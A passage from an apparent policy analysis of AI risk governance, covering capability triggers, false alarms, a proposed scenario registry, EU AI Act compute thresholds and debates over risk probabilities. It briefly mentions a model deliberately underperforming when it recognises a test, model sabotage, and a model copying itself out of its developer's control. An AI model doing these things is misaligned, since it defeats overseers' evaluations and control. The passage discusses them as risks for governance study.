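A developer should therefore compute the trigger for a range of doubling times and choose a response that works across that range. Misjudging the danger level matters less than misjudging the doubling time. If the danger began at 500 hours, the correct trigger would be half as high, and a company that had assumed 1,000 hours would lose one doubling time, or 3.6 months, of preparation. If the company assumed a doubling time of seven months when the real one was 3.6, it would lose nearly a year.

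### False alarms and missed signals

Lower triggers give more time to prepare but cause more false alarms. Suppose preparation should begin when a model reaches 10 hours, and that measurements are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. A test will place a 5-hour model above the trigger about one time in six, which is a false alarm, and a 20-hour model below it equally often, which is a missed signal. If the company lowers the trigger to 5 hours, it will miss the 20-hour model only about one time in 44, but the 5-hour model will cause a false alarm half the time.

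Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct a flaw that every run shares. Anthropic's review of the first year under its safety policy found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Weak prompting makes models look less capable, so the company can miss warning signs however often it repeats the test. The same can happen if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

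According to Mengesha, false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. A false alarm also hurts the company immediately, by delaying products and restricting customers, whereas much of the harm from a missed signal would fall on other people. A developer that sets its own trigger is therefore likely to set it too high.

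The "cannot rule out" standard, which Anthropic applied to Opus 4 and OpenAI to Astra, instead treats doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold as a reason to act. It works well while tests can still show that weaker models are below the threshold. Once models score near the maximum, the tests can no longer show this, and the company must either treat the threshold as reached by default or rely on opinion. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that ruling out its automated-research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like.

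Anthropic's solution at the time was to promise a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Crossing it would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of sabotage by its models. Writing a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a model, so an unnecessary report does little harm.

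The same reasoning favours several triggers instead of one. A company can begin less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring and security designs, at a low capability level where false alarms are common, and pause only on stronger evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research, but the policy does not set any.

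### Mengesha's case for coordinated responses

Even a well-placed trigger governs only one company's response to one kind of danger. Mengesha argues that developers' triggers are siloed because each policy covers only the company's own models and sorts hazards into separate categories, such as biology and cyberattacks. His examples of hazards that fall between these categories include a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. In such a crisis, companies, cloud providers and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time.

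He says the policies firmly commit companies to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That describes earlier versions of Anthropic's policy better than the current one. The difference strengthens his argument, because whether Anthropic delays now depends partly on what its competitors do.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Participants could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing power for good plans,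 and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their declared trigger was met.

Mengesha draws on institutions that already do parts of this. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. He also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they wanted the group to succeed. Mengesha thinks that knowing how others would respond makes it easier to act under this uncertainty.

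The registry would have been useful in the Astra case. OpenAI announced its own measures and promised to work with government agencies, but did not set out what cloud providers, power companies or rival developers should do if a model with these abilities escaped or a competitor released one. Filed plans could also help Anthropic decide whether its competitors' safeguards are strong enough to require a delay. They might equally show that a competitor does not intend to stop, which would release Anthropic from its promise.

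Mengesha concedes many obstacles. Companies benefit from staying vague because a published trigger limits their freedom when competition intensifies. A company that prepares for a crisis bears the full cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Rival states will not readily disclose their weaknesses, and some of the information could help attackers. The scenarios might be too narrow to cover new dangers or too broad to prepare for. Companies could file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and officials could mistake a full registry for real readiness. Industry or bureaucratic interests could also capture the panel that picks the scenarios.

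He proposes starting small, with domestic registries or agreements between a few willing companies or countries, and using procedures compatible enough to join up later. The minimum is scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. He argues that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions need practice.

This is persuasive for sharing plans but less so for the bonds. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data and still couldn't settle whether the July models had crossed a threshold that is more precise than most. An authority would need a clearer trigger than this before it could fairly take a company's money for ignoring it. Companies could choose observable events as triggers, such as a confirmed theft of model weights, but many of these happen only after prevention has failed.

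## Thresholds and revision clauses in AI law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what the model can do. The developer of a model that passes it must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

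A model may be just as capable with less training. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

The Commission can also change the figure. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. It would use a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, sets the current terms. A delegated act takes effect if neither institution objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Either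 can also revoke the delegated power at any time.

If the EU AI Act were read as an adaptive plan, training compute would be the signpost, 10^25 operations the trigger, and the developer's duties the prepared response. The Act contains no scenario ensemble or robustness criterion. It also sets no trigger for changing that threshold and leaves the Commission to decide when a change is necessary.

### What the EU has used so far

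| Mechanism | What starts it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of systemic risk | Training above 10^25 operations | In force since August 2025 |
| Designation of a model below the figure | A Commission decision | None mentioned in the Commission's mid-2026 account of its work |
| Change to the figure | The Commission finds it necessary | None in the official text of 27 July 2026 |
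| Review of banned and high-risk uses | The calendar, once a year | First report in May 2026 |
| Review of supervision and the AI Office | The calendar | Due by August 2028 |
| Review of the whole Act | The calendar | Due by August 2029 |
| Amendment by Parliament and Council | A political decision | New bans and later deadlines, July 2026 |

The review dates come from the European Commission's *Article 112*. Developers' duties began in August 2025. Over the following year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, collected information from developers and held compliance talks with them. The Commission calls such talks its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has also been able to demand access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide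 turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before these powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

For the first yearly review, the European Commission consulted member states, collected 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) identifies one potential gap in the list of banned practices: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission put off decisions on other concerns, such as therapy chatbots and political disinformation, mostly because it had little experience of how the rules worked.

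Seven weeks after the report, the EU adopted a law that bans such systems, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission can't add a ban by delegated act, so this one required legislation. The law passed quickly by European standards because Parliament and the Council were already negotiating it when the report came out, so the speed was not due to the review alone.

### How well training compute tracks capability

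A threshold based on training compute can apply before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will need before they start it. The capability tests in company policies come later and can understate what a model can do. Compute thresholds avoid both problems, but compute is only a proxy for what regulators want to know.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain that a model's training error falls fairly predictably with more computation, while the particular abilities it gains are hard to predict and can appear suddenly. They also note that reasoning models do better when they spend more computation on answering a question. The Act counts only training computation, so a developer can improve a model's answers this way without bringing it closer to the threshold.

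Better algorithms weaken the link further. Kolt and colleagues report that the computation used for training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Anthropic's example baseline for growth in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, is ninefold a year. The ratio of these rates suggests that algorithms become about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, using about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

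The threshold also covers more and more models that are far behind the frontier. A company whose training runs are at a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about 18 months if those runs grow 4.5-fold a year.

These two errors need opposite corrections. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so to keep the category to those models, the Commission would have to raise the compute threshold as they grow. To cover models with a fixed dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with making a virus, it would have to lower the threshold, because developers can reach that ability with less compute every year. The Commission can also designate a dangerous small model without lowering the threshold for everyone, but the AI Office has to notice the model first. Compute is therefore still useful as an early filter, although it doesn't measure how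 dangerous a model is.

### The case for adaptive regulation

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) sets out the case, associated with the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, for making adaptive regulation the default for emerging technologies. A regulation resembles a new technology in that it brings both benefits and unintended harms, and nobody knows at first how large either will be. Four features of emerging technologies should shape the rules:

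- Regulators start with little information, so they should check the results of a rule and correct it.
- The technology keeps changing, so they should schedule reviews and update the rule in steps.
- Extreme outcomes are possible, both good and bad. Regulators should specify which ones they mean and use scenarios to imagine them before they happen.
- Developers may react by getting round a rule or resisting it, so regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

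The AI Act handles the first two features better than the others. Its yearly review covers mainly past incidents, which can't reveal a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and the Commission left hypothetical risks out of its detailed analysis. A developer can also respond to the compute threshold by stopping training just below 10^25 operations and relying on more computation when the model answers questions.

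*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that, contrary to a common view, rapid technological change often does not demand similarly rapid lawmaking. This is a good argument against writing a new law for every new product, but it has less force against review clauses, since a review can also loosen a rule. The July 2026 law, for example, relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, partly because it was a burden on small firms.

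### Planned and discretionary change

Planned adaptation means deciding in advance when officials will reconsider a rule, or what evidence will lead them to change it. Discretionary change happens when those in power want it. Many of the Act's clauses combine the two by fixing a date for the review without constraining what follows.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a trigger for the EU's rules on listed high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and made 2 December 2027 the starting date.

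The trigger could therefore only have brought these rules forward, and only if the Commission had confirmed before June 2027 that everything was ready, which looked unlikely. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published just one of the standards by October 2026. Dropping the trigger gave companies a firm date and deprived the public of little more than a small chance of earlier protection. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the rules again.

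The original date was August 2026, and the Act contained no warning that it might change. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) treats such revisions as ordinary politics, in which some rules endure and others change with the political climate. Campaigners had warned against weakening the Act under American pressure. The missing standards were a practical justification for the delay, but companies that had prepared on time bore costs that slower competitors could postpone.

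### Legal certainty

The main legal objection to adaptive regulation is that if officials can rewrite a rule whenever technology changes, companies can't plan, and officials could use the power to favour or punish particular firms. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules to let people know precisely what their obligations are. Rules can still change, but people should be able to find out when and how they might change.

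Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, compared eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, on 14 measures of how well they can adapt. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he proposes keeping fundamental rights and liability rules in ordinary legislation and letting only technical parts, such as compute limits, change quickly. He wants published thresholds that trigger a review, and would let national authorities and technical bodies, as well as the Commission, start one. For example, member states that together have at least 35 percent of the EU's population could demand a review. Each scheduled review would have to end with a proposed change or a reasoned defence of the existing rule. For each change, a public log would record what prompted it, who was consulted and why officials made it.

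With these safeguards, a company would know what evidence might change the threshold and how much warning to expect, though not what the threshold will be in three years. The AI Act already provides part of this protection, because Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act and the Commission can't use one to rewrite the Act's basic definitions. However, the Act lacks the published thresholds for triggering a review.

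Adaptive rules can also stop companies from launching products. Regulators can count accidents and compliance bills, but not the products that a rule kept off the market. Comparing countries with different rules, or letting some companies test products under relaxed rules, gives only indirect evidence of this loss.

### Whether EU law can respond in time

Schrepel's larger complaint is that EU law adapts too little. He compares it to an immune system that detects pathogens but can't produce antibodies. About three-quarters of the eight laws require collecting some data on their effects, but six of them use phrases such as "where appropriate" that make action optional. Under all eight, only the Commission can initiate a revision.

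He overstates the case against the AI Act in two places. He writes that the European Commission can add high-risk uses to the list but not remove them, whereas the Commission describes a power to do both. He also writes that the Commission "may" propose amendments after new developments, but the Commission's edition of the official text has "shall, if necessary". The second error matters little in practice, because the Commission decides what is necessary.

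The first yearly review suggests that detection is a problem too. Its incident data ended in May 2025, almost a year before publication, and AI systems became much more capable in that year, so even a prompt response would have relied on old evidence. The database drew mostly on media coverage, and its summaries were often too short for the Commission to tell which rule applied. A delegated act then adds at least three months unless both institutions clear it early. Three months is most of the period over which AI time horizons double, at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

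Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should act sooner and on less evidence, because the case for strong intervention can weaken over time. Closing a border, for example, works before a disease has spread but not afterwards. Regulators might tighten a safety standard after interim tests show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. Kolt and colleagues also want measures that work at scale, such as automated monitoring, because human reviewers can't follow a fault through thousands of connected systems.

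The argument for early action depends on how harm grows. Suppose a real fault causes €1 million of harm now and the total doubles every month. After six months it has reached €64 million, while safeguards costing €2 million a month would have cost €12 million. If the harm instead grew by €1 million a month, it would total only €7 million, less than the cost of the safeguards. Early action is therefore easiest to defend when failures can spread between systems and the first measures are cheap. An early ban on a widely used product is harder to defend because the ban's costs may also spread.

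Kolt and colleagues disagree with Schrepel about published triggers. They note that nobody can tell what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk uses, but they don't think this is necessarily a defect. Detailed rules can't anticipate every event, and a broad standard leaves regulators free to respond to surprises. Each position is reasonable for some dangers, so regulators can publish triggers for risks they already understand, such as AI help with biological weapons, and keep some discretion for the rest.

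### The American withdrawal of June 2026

The United States has restricted AI models without a published trigger for doing so. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A 2026 executive order on early government access to new models called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

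The government's approach had the advantage of speed. The models were withdrawn and restored within 19 days, when an EU delegated act would normally still have been open to objections. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is a fairer comparison, but it did not take effect until August, and the AI Office prefers to start with talks. If the models posed an imminent danger, the weeks saved could have mattered a great deal. The government could also reverse its decision, which makes acting on incomplete evidence easier to justify.

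This approach made the government's decisions harder to predict. No public rule specified which ability or test result would lead to a withdrawal, or what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back. Its customers couldn't estimate how long the models would be unavailable. Other developers had to guess where the limit lay, and OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

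An unpublished trigger is harder to evade, since a developer can't stop just below a threshold it doesn't know. But the developer can't prepare safeguards for it either, which lengthens the lead time. Without stated criteria, outsiders also can't tell whether the models returned because Anthropic had fixed a problem, the alarm was false, or the government changed its mind.

A government could keep most of the speed of emergency withdrawals and still give developers some warning. It could publish the kinds of evidence that justify a withdrawal, let each order expire after 30 days unless officials renew it, and require officials to publish their reasons afterwards. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so it would not have needed renewal.

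## Whether the methods can do without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, advise officials against citing the probability of a disaster when they publish their reasons for restricting an AI model. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is mainly about the chance that AI causes human extinction. They argue that a democratic state that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification they can examine. If a government cited a 10 percent chance of disaster to stop a company from releasing its model openly, the company could fairly ask where that figure came from.

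### The case against point estimates

Insurers can justify their figures with records of accidents among similar drivers, but there is no such record for extinction caused by AI. People have proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but these don't show whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current technology, not the future systems people worry about. Astronomers have no record of modern civilisation-ending asteroid strikes either, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate the effects of a large one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government develop.

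The remaining source of probabilities is personal judgment, and judgments differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among forecasting experts. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

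A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to believe about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell from their scores that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. They don't object to forecasting milestones, such as AI's economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on those.

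This is a strong argument against letting policy depend on one number, but it gives less support to the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They want governments to adopt measures that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The question matters because a measure that does slightly more harm than good in low-risk futures but prevents a catastrophe in high-risk ones would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, even though it could have the smallest maximum regret. They reply in effect that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but a policy can satisfy it without being robust.

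In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the positive side of this position. They favour a broad portfolio of defences and say that resilience, the most neglected of them, must become central. They look beyond making models safe and limiting their spread because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. That expectation is a judgment about likelihood, though they give no number.

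A month later, in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé introduced a guide to managing AI risks. Three researchers wrote the guide with support from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. It advises governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the capacity to adapt, rather than focus solely on predicting probabilities and impacts. Officials may know, for example, that AI can help with some cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks to expect. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer whether the cause is an AI agent, a human criminal or a faulty update, so its managers don't need a separate estimate for each.

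### Likelihoods that choices imply

A government can't make every hospital, port and power station resilient, so it has to choose which to leave exposed. Defenders of probabilities argue that this choice reveals what the government thinks is likely, whether or not it writes down a number. A government that refuses to spend €100 million on a defence that would prevent €20 billion of damage in an attack is acting as if the chance of the attack were below 0.5 percent. If officials would be embarrassed to say so in public, they should reconsider the decision, but they can only find this out by doing the calculation.

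Someone who uses a different criterion can resist this inference. A government that minimises its maximum regret would buy the defence however unlikely the damage was, because needlessly spending €100 million is a much smaller regret than failing to prevent €20 billion of damage. But the same government would also have to prepare for an alien invasion, unless it had left that future out of the ensemble as too unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about aliens, and since the harm would be enormous, the only plausible reason is that an invasion is unlikely.

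Similar judgments appear in the examples already described. CFG discarded combinations of conditions that it found implausible. The managers of the California water agency chose a plan that still failed in 25 cases. They must have considered those cases unlikely enough, or mild enough, to accept.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that everyone has an implicit model of where the world is heading. She asks by how much restrictions would increase the risk from AI, if they would increase it at all, and which range of estimates policies should suit, if they should suit a range. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, so numbers at least show where people disagree.

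Forecasters can also use numbers to combine scattered evidence. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the press published confident articles saying that it would not. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began. This shows that forecasts of an unusual event can be useful, but people who estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 have no evidence comparable to the troop movements, and they will not learn within weeks whether they were right.

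Numbers also expose inconsistencies, as one of Hickman's own examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. One percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the sceptic's first estimate should have been at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried". But the mistake also shows how hard it is to reason about very small probabilities, even for someone who works on forecasting.

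### Expected value with wide estimates

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine these probabilities, but advises governments to make their best guess and maximise expected value anyway. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) treat this as the main alternative to RDM. They object that the policy favoured by a best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

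Some people who estimate AI risk try to avoid false precision by giving a distribution. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But he calls such averages misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to present the whole spread. This is more honest, but it makes no difference to a single irrevocable choice based on expected value. If someone gives equal weight to a risk of 0.1 percent and a risk of 10 percent, the average is about 5 percent, and expected value leads to the same choice as it would if they were sure of that average.

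The spread does matter if the government can learn more before it commits. If a two-year research programme could show which of the two figures is right, taking a cheap first step and deciding later may have the highest expected value. A defender of expected value can therefore recommend an adaptive plan, and so disagrees with RDM less than it first appears.

Others keep a set of probability distributions without averaging them. Philosophers compare the set to a committee in which each member holds one of the distributions. The difficulty is how the committee should decide. One rule permits any policy that at least one member considers best. If the members' estimates of AI risk run from 0.1 to 10 percent, this rule might permit both strict licensing and no licensing. Another rule ranks policies by the lowest expected value any member assigns them, so each policy's rank depends only on the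 member most pessimistic about it.

Mogensen and Thorstad think these rules give extreme members too much weight. In their view, a policy that does well according to most of the moderate members deserves credit for that, even if it does slightly worse according to the extreme ones. This is their decision-theoretic argument for valuing robustness. It depends on being able to say that one policy does well according to more members than another does, and the first of their two challenges to RDM concerns this kind of counting.

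### Counting futures as a hidden probability

Analysts usually apply robust satisficing by counting the futures in which each policy gives acceptable results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that operations researchers noticed in 1972 that ranking policies by this count is the same as treating all futures as equally likely. If policies score one point in each future where they are acceptable and zero elsewhere, one that is acceptable in 170 of 200 futures averages 0.85, which is its expected score when every future has the same probability.

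The assumption that all futures are equally likely can decide which policy looks better. Suppose policy A fails in 30 of 200 futures, all with fast AI progress, while policy B fails in 40, all with slow progress. A fails in fewer futures, so it looks better. But if each of the 30 futures where A fails is twice as likely as any other future, A has a 26 percent chance of failing (60/230) and B has a 17 percent chance (40/230).

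Analysts can also build in such weights without noticing. If they vary the doubling time of AI capabilities evenly between 3 and 12 months, a third of their futures will have a doubling time under 6 months. If they instead vary the number of doublings per year evenly between one and four, which covers the same range, two-thirds will. A policy that fails when the doubling time is under 6 months then fails in twice as many of the futures, even though the analysts' beliefs about AI are the same.

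Counting failures does not mislead if one plan fails only in futures where the other fails too, because the first plan is then at least as likely to succeed under any probabilities. The long-term dominance that Kalra and Groves found is an even stronger result of this kind. An RDM study could report whether one plan fails only where the other does, which would be more informative than each plan's total number of failures.

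Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence of counting, but only for the committee version. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence is too thin to support any precise view, no committee member is correct, so the share of members who approve a policy isn't a probability. However, writers on RDM often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists but people don't know it. In that case, weighting the members produces a single average, as it did with the 0.1 and 10 percent.

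The defence fails altogether when analysts count plain futures, since exactly one of those will happen. Most RDM studies do count futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge of smuggling in probabilities harder to evade here. The charge applies when someone uses the number of failures to choose between policies. The studies can still search for the conditions under which a policy fails, because that requires no weights.

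### Why settle for "good enough"

In their second challenge, Mogensen and Thorstad accept that robustness is desirable but ask why a policy should get full credit for being merely acceptable. The domain criterion also rewards robustness, but in its original form it counts only the probability distributions under which a policy has the highest expected value. RDM writers sometimes appeal to Herbert Simon, the economist who described how people examine options one at a time and stop at the first that meets their needs, which saves effort when searching takes a lot of work. But once RDM analysts have a list of policies, they compare them side by side, so saving effort doesn't explain why they should settle for an acceptable policy instead of looking for the best one.

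A better explanation comes from voting theory. Mogensen and Thorstad treat each committee member as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter names one favourite, as in most national elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every acceptable policy, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If someone replaces the mixture with two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may divide evenly between them. The tax then wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30, although no voter has changed sides. With approval voting, most people who accept one version of the mixture would also accept the other, so both would stay ahead of the tax.

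This problem is worse for policies than for candidates, because an analyst can divide any proposal into any number of versions. Dividing a proposed licence for AI models into five versions with different fees should not make the government more likely to end up with no licence.

Approval voting protects against this only if "acceptable" means the same thing whatever other policies are available. RDM studies often define it by regret, which depends on the available policies. If a policy scores 7 in some future and the best alternative scores 8, its regret is 1. Adding an option that scores 12 raises the first policy's regret to 5, so it may now count as a failure though its score hasn't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that this fits catastrophes better, since a planet that becomes uninhabitable is a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented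 it and regret is therefore zero.

RAND originally used regret because decision-makers don't want to look foolish afterwards when their choice is compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this less important than avoiding split votes, so their defence of robust satisficing would require RDM analysts to change their usual practice. A fixed threshold can also be too easy to meet. All twenty of CFG's options passed in all five futures, so an approval vote would have ended in a tie. Decision-makers then have to choose among the acceptable policies on other grounds, and setting the threshold is itself a value judgment.

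Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. They think approval voting improves on naming a single favourite, but it may not be better than voting systems that need no threshold, such as those in which voters rank all the options. They conclude that robust satisficing deserves more clarification and assessment.

### The methods as heuristics for institutions

Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends the methods on more practical grounds. Philosophers distinguish between what makes a decision right and a good procedure for reaching it. Someone who calculated the expected value of every act towards their family would probably treat them worse, even by the standard of expected value, than someone who acted out of love. Thorstad proposes that RDM and related methods are decision procedures, specifically heuristics, which deliberately ignore some information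 to reach good decisions with reasonable effort.

Thorstad answers the objection that governments should simply maximise expected value. A probabilistic model good enough to match deep-uncertainty methods would cost more than most institutions can afford, and many reputable consultants would refuse to build one. A more detailed model can even predict worse when data are scarce, because it fits chance patterns in the data that won't recur. Thorstad also answers critics who say the methods are just old decision rules under a new name. The methods do use rules that are decades old, but they add procedures for building models, finding new options and deciding when to stop the analysis.

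The argument about resources is strongest for methods that need fewer of them, such as written scenarios, which Thorstad also counts among the heuristics. It therefore supports exercises like those of CFG and GO-Science at least as much as full simulation.

Thorstad doesn't address the charge of hidden probabilities in this defence, but treating the methods as heuristics makes that charge less damaging. A heuristic can use equal weights as a shortcut without claiming that the futures are equally likely. For example, investors who divide their money equally among types of asset sometimes do as well as those with complex strategies. But Thorstad justifies heuristics partly by saying that they often maximise expected value, so judging whether a heuristic works well still involves probabilities.

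There is little evidence on that question. In their paper, Mogensen and Thorstad noted that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of policies chosen with RDM. The failure of older methods under deep uncertainty doesn't show that RDM does better than other alternatives. Decisions with quicker results, such as when to allow automated vehicles, could provide evidence sooner.

### Asking how likely failure would have to be

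Analysts can also wait to consider likelihood until scenario discovery has shown which conditions make a policy fail. They then calculate how likely those conditions would have to be to change the choice of policy. The water agency's managers, for example, could have asked only whether the three conditions that made their plan fail were likely enough to occur together to justify the extra effort.

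A 2000 study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, which is Mogensen and Thorstad's main example, worked this way. It compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. A search algorithm selected 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions, and the analysts identified the five uncertain factors that mattered most to the choice. They then drew a map whose axes were the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. The combination did better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Two officials with different estimates of these probabilities could use the map to discover that they supported the same policy.

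For a measure that reduces a single risk, the threshold is easy to calculate:

likelihood needed = cost of the measure ÷ (harm × share of the risk it removes)

In this illustration, a safety measure costs €100 billion. Human extinction counts as the loss of 8 billion lives at €1 million each, or €8,000 trillion, leaving out future generations. The next table compares the likelihood needed to justify the cost with the median estimates from the 2022 tournament.

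| Share of the risk removed | Likelihood of extinction needed | AI experts (3 percent) | Forecasting experts (0.38 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.0025 percent | Adopt | Adopt |
| 1 percent | 0.125 percent | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.1 percent | 1.25 percent | Adopt | Reject |
| 0.01 percent | 12.5 percent | Reject | Reject |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, but this affects the decision in only one row. In the other rows, the groups would learn more by studying how well the measure works than by arguing about the chance of extinction. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, and they can't learn that from an overall probability of doom.

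The size of the harm is also uncertain, but analysts can study it separately from its likelihood. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would work better for a cyberattack on power grids than for extinction. If someone counts extinction as an infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, the likelihood needed to justify a measure falls to zero, and any measure that helps at all seems worth any price. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

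Their opposition to restricting AI development also doesn't depend on the risk being low, because they expect restrictions to increase it. If they are right, the share of the risk removed in the formula is negative, so no likelihood of extinction could justify the policy, and a higher likelihood would make it a worse choice.

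## Value judgments in the choice of criteria and scenarios

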